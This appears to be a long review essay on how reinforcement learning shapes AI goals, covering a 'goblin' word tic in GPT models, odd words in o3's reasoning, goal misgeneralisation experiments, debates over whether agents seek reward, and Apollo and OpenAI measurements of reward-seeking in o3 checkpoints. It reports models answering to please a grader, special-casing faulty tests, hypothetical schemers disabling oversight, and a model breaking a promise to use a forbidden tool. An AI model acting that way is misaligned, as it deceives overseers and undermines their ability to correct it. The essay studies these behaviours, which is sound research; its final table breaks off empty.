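The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to answers without them. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in others. Mentions could still be far more common with the instructions. For example, a doubling could take them from 10 to 20 percent of Nerdy answers but only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of other answers.

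OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Rewarding a playful style makes the model produce the tic more often, because some of the rewarded answers contain it. When developers reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, the tic becomes more likely still. If one answer in a thousand mentioned a goblin at first, and the selection of examples doubled the odds in each round, about 3 percent of answers would mention goblins after five rounds, although no single round made much difference.

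The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This distinction fits the definition in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) of a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate. Word counts alone can't identify tics, because they include relevant uses, such as "frog" in an answer about ponds.

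OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the words in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them from training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and even without the Nerdy personality it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. The increase doesn't show how much of the habit came from the fine-tuning data and how much from the reward, since OpenAI may not have removed either in time.

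OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. It forbids talk of goblins and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. People outside the company noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing the disposition behind it. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction.

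Few other tics have such a clear history. Wu and colleagues review research on words such as "delve" that language models overuse in scientific writing. That research points to training on people's preferences as a plausible contributor, but the mechanism is still unsettled. Few comparable measurements exist for the newest models.

### A tic or a small paperclip problem

The agent's spin had no effect on its reward, but creature words such as "goblin" were associated with higher scores under the Nerdy personality. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so the accident was in the design of the reward. The habit was unrewarded only outside the Nerdy setting, where the model also used creature words even though that reward never applied.

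Some commentators see this case as a small version of the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns every resource it can get into paperclips. They make the comparison because developers rewarded a narrow target, and the model picked up a feature that went with it, which then spread to situations where the target was irrelevant. The model didn't need to plan or understand its own training for this to happen. A similar shift in how a model judges evidence or uses its tools could go unnoticed for longer than a strange noun, which is easy to search for.

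The paperclip machine is dangerous because it pursues paperclips. It makes plans, gathers resources and would stop anyone who got in its way. OpenAI's account contains no sign that its model had the goal of mentioning goblins. A model with that goal might steer conversations towards folklore, choose tasks that let it write about creatures, give up some accuracy to fit one in, or look for a way round the instruction in Codex. The spread to raccoons and pigeons shows that the model had learned something broader than one word, but a general tendency to use that kind of metaphor would explain the spread without any such goal.

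On present evidence, a tic is therefore a better explanation than a goal. The case supports the paperclip argument's claim about training, since a poorly aimed reward can produce behaviour that spreads well beyond the setting the reward was meant for. It does not support the further claim that such behaviour leads to an agent that plans for it.

### Odd words in o3's reasoning

Idle habits are harder to identify in the text a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI trained o3 by RL to reason at length before it replies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that o3's reasoning used ordinary words in peculiar ways. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, lists "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "watchers", "gloom" and "marinade" among them.

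These words became much more common as OpenAI trained the model to be more capable. Their use grew even faster on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on tasks relevant to alignment. This makes it less likely that the model uses them mainly to hide something from overseers, since it has little to hide when answering a science question. Their meanings also shift with context, and nobody has been able to compile a stable dictionary of them.

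The words may have become more common during training because they help the model reason, or because of how training assigns credit. If "marinade" often appeared in reasoning that led to correct answers, training could have strengthened it even if it contributed nothing. The words may also be useful regardless of their meaning. Each extra token gives a language model another round of computation, so a string of odd words might give it more time to compute, as pacing did for the Sokoban network.

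Similar language appears in other models. *The unintelligibility is ours* finds "marinade" and "illusions" in published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and suggests that these models may share a base model with o3. A shared base model would explain why the same words recur, whatever their function. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* also reports strange reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4. If so, strange reasoning isn't unique to OpenAI's training, although these particular words may be.

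To test whether the odd words in a chain of reasoning have a function, an investigator could delete them and let the model continue from there. A single sentence usually only changes how likely each answer is, so the investigator would have to compare many continuations with and without the words. If accuracy fell, the investigator could then put the same number of neutral tokens in their place. If that restored accuracy, the words probably only gave the model more time, and if it didn't, they probably carried some content. Editing the reasoning could also lower accuracy even if the odd words had no function, because the result is unlike the text the model learned to produce and might confuse it.

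## Learned preferences that differ from the reward

A robot that keeps circling in front of a worthless parcel may be acting out of habit, or it may have come to prefer circling. Its reward depends only on parcels, so such a preference would be a goal that nobody specified. Researchers disagree about whether RL can produce goals like this, and more broadly about whether agents trained on a reward end up wanting that reward.

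### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) examines trained programs that pursue objectives of their own. Mikulik, one of its authors, explained the central distinction more simply in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). Something can be optimised for a purpose without having any goals, as a bottle cap is. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans do have goals, but replication is rarely one of them. If it were, Mikulik notes, far more people would donate sperm and eggs.

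Knowing what training rewarded isn't enough to determine whether an agent has a goal, or which one. Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to find the exit door in mazes where this door is always red. Its trainers then move it to mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exit, or it might twitch and walk into walls. It might also find a red object every time, quickly and competently. In that case it would seem to have the goal of reaching red things, although training rewarded it for reaching exits.

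Mikulik argues that the reward can't be the agent's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, and nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. The last premise is too strong, since people try to secure a good posthumous reputation, which they will never observe. An agent could likewise pursue reward by predicting which actions will earn it, but it would first have to learn to make such predictions and act on them.

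### Turner's argument

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise for reward. He limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and its widely used refinement PPO. He expected to reach similar conclusions about other methods but had analysed them less.

During training, reward affects the agent only by changing its parameters, and these changes strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the updates strengthen computations such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". They could strengthen a computation about reward only if the network already had one and it had contributed to the action.

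Turner compares reward to the colour of a room's walls. If the walls are blue whenever a robot puts rubbish away, we don't expect the robot to learn to tidy up for the sake of blue walls, and he sees no better reason to expect it to tidy up for the sake of reward. He concludes that reward builds dispositions into an agent, and that a desire for reward is only one it could build.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The definition concerns choices, so it could apply to an agent with no internal representation of reward. He also claims that designers should choose rewards for the behaviour that the training updates will produce, rather than treat the reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is.

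Turner argues that if the robot eventually worked out what the button does, it would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away. This argument assumes that the robot already cares about putting rubbish away and can foresee how training would change it. Turner allows that capable agents may also develop a weaker interest in reward, and he accepted in 2025 that pretraining could give a language model thoughts about reward before RL begins.

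### Does selection favour agents that want reward?

According to some well-known theorems, certain RL methods eventually find a policy that earns the maximum reward, however the agent behaves at first. Turner replies that these theorems require far more exploration than any real agent does. An agent may never learn to seek a reward it hasn't encountered, just as someone who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding the drug may be.

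The best objection from Turner's critics does not rely on the theorems. Training favours policies that earn more reward, and an agent that understands its situation well can earn more by doing what it expects will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents receive reward exactly when they reach the only red object, an agent that wants red objects earns as much as one that wants reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who mainly want fitness.

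One critic found the comparison with evolution weak, because many things besides evolution shape what people want. The critic also pointed out that wanting to complete the task and wanting reward earn an agent the same reward only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which it rarely does. For example, the grader for OpenAI's Nerdy personality tended to favour answers with creature words, so an agent that cared only about answering well would have missed some reward.

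A toy calculation shows that the answer to the dispute depends on how often the agent aims at reward to begin with, and on whether doing so earns more. Suppose an agent sometimes aims at the task and sometimes at reward, and that aiming at reward earns 0.05 more on average. A single parameter sets how often it does each, as in the spin example, and the learning rate is 1. If the agent starts out aiming at reward in 10 percent of episodes, average updates take about 270 episodes to raise this to 50 percent. If it starts at 0.1 percent, they take about 20,000. If it never aims at reward, training has no such behaviour to strengthen. If the two aims earn the same, average updates don't change how often the agent pursues each.

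The critics are right that imperfect rewards create pressure towards reward-seeking, but as Turner argues, this pressure acts only on what the agent already does. The agent could also earn the missing 0.05 without caring about reward itself, which would be less worrying. It could learn a few exceptions, such as using creature words when the Nerdy instructions are present.

Researchers also keep the algorithms and settings that produce high rewards and drop the others, so the field may move towards reward maximisers even if a single training run does not. One critic predicted that Dreamer, a powerful method that learns a model of its environment, would produce a maze-solver that looks more like a maximiser than one trained with PPO. But researchers can select only on the scores they measure, so they will also keep an agent that pursues something other than reward, as long as pursuing its goal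 also earns high rewards in every test.

Part of the disagreement is about wording, since RL researchers who say the agent's job is to maximise reward are often describing only the training problem. One of the 2019 report's authors told Turner that the report's argument already relied on his basic point, but Turner believed few of his colleagues had absorbed it.

### Target states and success metrics

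The word "goal" adds to the confusion because it can mean either a target state or a success metric. A target state is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a measure of how valuable a state is, such as the strength of the brain's reward signal when someone eats the ice cream. Agents often acquire their target states by optimising for a success metric.

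On this account, Turner is right that agents usually do not have reward as a target state, but reward can still be something they optimise for. The argument is strongest for agents that keep learning while they act. Such an agent has to weigh what it already likes against the chance of discovering something better, which requires a common scale. Many neuroscientists believe that animals compare food, rest and other options on such a scale.

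The argument is weaker for an agent whose parameters no longer change. It has target states, but nothing adjusts them, and it may not compute a success metric. Even during policy-gradient training, the training program uses the reward to make updates, so whether the agent optimises for reward depends on whether we count the training program as part of the agent.

This distinction is different from the one between means and ends, since both means and ends can be target states. The warehouse robot could have a completed circle as a target state even though its success metric in training counted only parcels.

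### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments soon produced agents like the one in the red-door example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguished two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may stop acting sensibly, which is a capability failure, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralisation.

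Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents from ten training runs with different random seeds behaved consistently.

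The designers rewarded the CoinRun agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. It scored poorly in the new levels because it was pursuing something that had only coincided with the reward in training. OpenAI's boat, by contrast, scored well on a reward that its designers had chosen badly.

To test whether the agent was running to the wall or simply running right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not depend significantly on whether a coin was visible. An agent that pursued this estimate would have stayed by the wall, so this one pursued neither the reward nor the estimate that had guided its training. This supports Turner's view, but only for a small agent that had no opportunity to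 learn what reward is.

It is less clear that the agent had a goal at all. Moving right is almost one of its actions, so reactions such as "go right and jump at obstacles" could produce much the same play. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. After they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. This is better evidence of a goal, because every maze was different, so the agent had to find a new route each time.

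More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In the maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region during training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner loses only about 0.1 percent of its average reward, so training that approximately maximises the average can leave this behaviour unchanged. The paper proposes minimising worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. The agent misses the whole reward in the exceptional maze, so this kind of training concentrates on that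 maze. The paper proves that exact minimax training rules out goal misgeneralisation as it defines the term. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find the ideal policy. They also need a training environment that can produce the exceptional maze.

### A maze agent with several goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner (2023), studied one of the corner-seeking agents. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. The agent went to the corner in only some mazes and went to the cheese in others.

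The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The distances were the straight line from the corner to the cheese, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

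The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese affected the agent's choice even when the number of steps was the same. An agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both for delay, should care only about steps, so it would have no reason to favour cheese that was close by but behind a wall. The team concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of cheese. Its preferences therefore depended on context in a way that a simple utility function over the two destinations does not capture.

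Mini and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the network. Halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels, each a small map of the maze, tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a spot with no cheese by raising one of the network's 32,768 activations at this stage.

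Editing the channels gave only partial control. The agent was harder to steer to spots far from its usual path to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The team's online post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, also corrects its own earlier description of the agent as having one goal for the cheese and one for the corner. In some mazes the agent went to neither, and the researchers had at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

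### Preferences that persist from earlier training

Agents can also have preferences between things they never had to compare in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained in a second stage with another object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes that contained two objects, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

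The agents could have chosen erratically, since training had not ranked the objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the rest. Each agent's preferences were therefore largely coherent, meaning that a single ranking described most of them.

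What the agents had learned to value in the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2} \, \phi$$

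where $w$ lists the values of the features, $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest, and $c$ is the level that training aims for. The table shows the result for an agent that starts with all values at zero, with $c = 1$, and trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
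| Value of ring | 0 | 0.25 |
| Red cross in total | 1 | 1.25 |
| Red ring in total | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent learned less about rings in the second stage because red already supplied half of the required value. In this simplified case, the agent would even prefer the old red cross to the red ring it had just learned to find. The real agents showed the same general pattern. A feature shared by both objects became stronger and limited what the agents learned about the new feature, and reversing the two stages could change their final preferences.

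The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and it predicted two-stage agents' preferences well even when Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents. A version that left out stage order did nearly as well, so order explains a fairly small part of the variation.

Which feature an agent learns to follow is harder to predict across experiments. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so their measurements may not apply elsewhere.

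### Language models

Direct tests of goal misgeneralisation in language-model agents trained by RL are scarce. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites OpenAI's InstructGPT as a possible early example. The model gave competent answers to questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. It may have learned to be informative even when its developers also wanted it to be harmless. This was a conjecture, and a reward that failed to penalise harmful answers could produce the same behaviour.

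*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a clearer theoretical reason to expect learned preferences to differ from the reward. It considers a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what label a human engineer would give. Both score perfectly in training, so the labels give no reason to favour either, but they differ on code that would fool the engineer. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment that fits several goals can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

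*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. The model's performance declined as the task became harder but stayed about the same when the grid changed and the difficulty did not. Its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's. This suggests that such agents can steer towards a goal, but the study did not test what happens when a goal learned in training conflicts with the assigned one.

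In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. A model that keeps to one solution may prefer it, but training may also have narrowed its choices because several solutions earned the same reward.

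### How a means becomes an end

A seemingly arbitrary preference may have started as a useful step toward reward. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

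The reward was correct in this case, but the agent learned to value the keys themselves. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests. The agent revealed this preference by collecting surplus keys, which an agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have left alone.

The same confusion can also come from the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state environment to show that a small amount of this confusion is enough to cause misalignment. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, with a reward of $-1$ per step, and then a goal state with a large reward $M$. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state.

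Suppose $M$ is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under this faulty reward, the cycle earns $105/102$, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward will stay there forever, getting a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible. Any mistaken reward above about 0.99, only 1 percent of the reward at the goal, would have the same effect.

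In general, Marklund and colleagues say that a faulty reward $\hat r$ conflates means and ends if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ measures how good the future looks from each state, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state once $M$ is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The danger arises where the real goal can be reached only rarely and the means can be enjoyed again and again.

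Reward models learned from people's choices are especially prone to this. People who compare two short clips of behaviour consider where each clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it, but the standard method assumes they consider only what happens. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single step and people take into account where it leaves the agent, the learned reward can equal $V_*$ plus a constant, so it reflects only the agent's prospects. In an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learned reward favoured climbing a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

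The agent on the ladder was doing what its reward favoured, while the agent with the keys had a preference that its reward did not justify. An investigator can tell these cases apart by scoring the odd action with the reward used in training. If the warehouse robot's designers had given it a little reward for looking around before each pick-up, that reward might fully explain its circle.

### Blocking the usual route

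The crate test for the warehouse robot relies on the same idea as moving the cheese. An agent that prefers an outcome should find a new route to it when something blocks the usual one, while an agent acting only on an impulse should not.

In a small grid-world example, Langosco and colleagues compared two policies that had done equally well in training. One always went to the place where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. The other had memorised its moves from the usual starting square and acted at random elsewhere. The researchers compared how well each policy's movements fitted two explanations, an agent heading for some square and a fixed rule for moving. They estimated a probability of more than 99.9 percent that the first policy was goal-directed and about 7 percent that the second was.

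With the warehouse robot, the investigator should leave open space a few metres from the crate and check that the robot can get round a similar crate to make a delivery. If it can't, a failure to circle elsewhere could be due to a lack of skill. The investigator should also put the crate in places the robot didn't encounter in training, because the robot could have learned a separate reaction to each familiar obstacle.

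The result is hardest to interpret when the robot skips the circle and picks up the parcel. It may have only an impulse to circle, which the crate failed to trigger, or its preference for circling may be too weak for it to make the trip. The investigator can test this by moving the open space closer until circling there takes hardly any extra time. If the robot still never circles there, it probably has no preference for circling. Otherwise, the longest detour it accepts roughly measures how strong the preference is.

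## Whether agents come to seek reward itself

A user asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number, and it answered 4. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model had reasoned that it should give an even number. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate reward-seeking, which means choosing actions according to what the agent believes its grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), has a stranger example, in which a model added text-processing code unrelated to its task because a hidden grading file checked for it.

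Both actions look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know about the grader. The warehouse robot could be circling for the same kind of reason, even if its belief about the grader is false. OpenAI's boat scored very well but was not reward-seeking in this sense, because nothing suggests that it had any idea of a grader.

Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens only what an agent already does. This argument is less reassuring for language models, because they are trained on text about graders and rewards before RL begins.

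### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to predict which motivations an agent will have after training. Their behavioural selection model treats the agent as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are parts of its processing that influence what it does. A pattern could be a wish to please the user or a habit of editing failing tests. A pattern survives if the actions it causes lead training to keep it. We can therefore predict an agent's motivations by estimating how strongly the actions each candidate causes would lead training to keep it.

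The model uses a causal graph of the outcomes that the agent's actions can influence. For a coding agent, a simplified graph is a single chain:

1. The agent writes code that passes the tests.
2. The grader gives it a high score.
3. Training strengthens the pattern that produced the code.
4. The pattern influences what the model does after its release.
5. That influence has further effects, which could include long-term power.

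An agent could want any of these outcomes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that can fit training about equally well. "Fitness" here means success at being selected.

| Motivation | What the agent wants | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence after release, or something just before it in the chain, such as a high score | Scoring well is its aim or leads directly to it |
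| Schemer | Something that its influence after release would make possible, such as long-term power | It has to get through training first |
| Kludge | Many local things, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Together, these happen to earn high scores |

Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake that makes every correct program fail it. The agent can get full marks by writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer that test checks for. A fitness-seeker does this for the score, and a schemer does it because training might change it if it scored low. A kludge may do it because one of its drives is to make failing tests pass. The update depends only on the action and the score, which are the same for all three, so it cannot favour one motive over another.

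More varied training helped with the CoinRun agent because moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. It helps less with a fitness-seeker, because one that understands the change will do whatever the designers reward in the new situations.

The three motivations can lead to very different behaviour after release. A schemer might disable oversight once it had a good chance of succeeding. A fitness-seeker might try to take control of its own score. A kludge would probably keep special-casing tests. But its drives suit the situations it trained in, so it is less likely to pursue a new and ambitious plan competently. Redwood Research suspects that kludges are less dangerous for this reason.

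### What decides between motives that score equally

When three motivations earn the same reward, the reward can't determine which one the network learns, just as it can't determine which of the six shortest routes across the grid an agent takes. Something else must, and the obvious candidate is what the network was already disposed to do.

The formula for training with a KL penalty gives a rough picture. Suppose that at first a model acts on local drives 90 percent of the time, on a wish for high scores 9 percent of the time, and on a long-term goal 1 percent of the time. The local drives earn 0.9 on average and the other two earn 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies each share by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales:

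| Motivation | Share before | Average reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | 90% | 0.9 | 55% |
| Wish for high scores | 9% | 1 | 41% |
| Long-term goal | 1% | 1 | 4.5% |

The wish for high scores stays nine times as common as the long-term goal because both earned a reward of 1. If the local drives also earned 1, none of the three shares would change. Real motives overlap more than this, but the example shows why we would need to know the starting shares to predict the outcome, and nobody knows them.

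According to a well-known counting argument, possible schemers vastly outnumber possible fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to get through training. If training picks more or less at random among the motives that score well, it will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Critics object that there is no reason to assume the possible goals are equally likely. The same kind of counting would predict that neural networks fail on new examples, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than generalise. Networks often generalise well, so they must be much more likely to learn some functions than others.

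A defender can reply that the goals need not be equally likely, as long as their number outweighs any bias against them. If there are a million suitable long-term goals and each is a thousand times less likely than a wish for high scores, schemers are still a thousand times more likely overall. But if each is ten million times less likely, fitness-seekers are ten times more likely. The argument then depends on the size of the bias, which we can't learn by counting goals.

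Redwood Research uses simplicity to reason about the network's prior, meaning its bias toward some goals over others. A single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage over a kludge of narrower goals because training reinforces it in more situations. Scheming requires an extra step that other single goals don't. The agent has to remember that it wants a high score only for the sake of something else, and that it should stop pursuing scores when they no longer serve that purpose. If the agent never uses this step in training, the step might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker, which wants a high score for its own sake.

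Neither point is decisive. A goal that is simple to state may be hard to reach by training a pretrained model that already has many local drives, and strengthening those drives could require less change. The schemer's extra step might also require little computation for a capable model that reasons about everything it does, or the model might make use of that step during training.

The behavioural selection model also leaves things out, as one of its two authors has since stressed. Agents may change their motives by reflecting on them, and may pick up new ones from each other after release. Developers can also change which motives score well. In inoculation prompting, they tell the agent during training that it may exploit the grader, so an agent that only wants to follow instructions can also earn the full reward. The behavioural selection model is therefore best read as a list of candidate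 motives, which only experiments can tell apart.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest experiment would be to state in the prompt what the grader rewards and see whether the model complies, but capable models often recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a model that sided with users over the grader, which looked like loyalty to users, but did so because it thought graders would reward that choice.

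The team instead changed the model's beliefs before the test, using synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if some claim were true. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred. They left out how AI models behaved, because the model might simply have imitated that behaviour.

The preferences concerned three matters of coding style: whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason of its own to favor either option.

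Changing one belief at a time did not work, because a model could infer other beliefs from the one that changed. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and began using them. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes could infer that users like it too, and comply for the users' sake.

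Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain feature, such as list comprehensions, and that another party prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $R_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $R_2$ of the second copy's, the gap is

$$R_1 - R_2$$

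Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be about zero if the model ignored both parties, and negative if it followed the other party.

Percentages become awkward near the extremes, because a rate of 95 percent can rise by only five points. The main analysis therefore compares log-odds, the logarithm of how often the feature appears divided by how often it doesn't:

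$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

In the example, this is $1.39 - (-0.85) = 2.23$.

The design would also work for a warehouse robot controlled by a language model. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards circling while the warehouse's owner wants straight routes, and the other would learn the opposite. If the first copy circled much more than the second, the robot's circling would depend on what it believed about the grader. If both copies circled as often as before, and tests showed that they had adopted the new beliefs, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation for the circling.

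### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in an RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. The team compared the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, two at a time. For each of the six pairs, they trained copies of each checkpoint on three features in two directions. This gave 36 copies per checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

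On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to any authority they read about, those gaps should have grown too. The gap between users and EU law probably grew somewhat, so the contrast is imperfect.

The rise was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on a set of ordinary agentic coding exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma. On the dilemma tasks, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

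The most serious rival explanation is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the invented documents. Among the longest chains of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one. When the team kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, which weakens the check.

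Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since the rise also appeared among answers of similar length. Another possibility is that later checkpoints thought more like software engineers, who are more used to getting style rules from a grader than from a company's leadership. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they had not yet done so.

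By contrast, two checkpoints from the run looked similar on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking. They reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

### Broken promises

Coding style matters little in itself, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one task, the model needed a certain editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor would grant it the necessary rights only if it promised never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy promised and then used the tool anyway.

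| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
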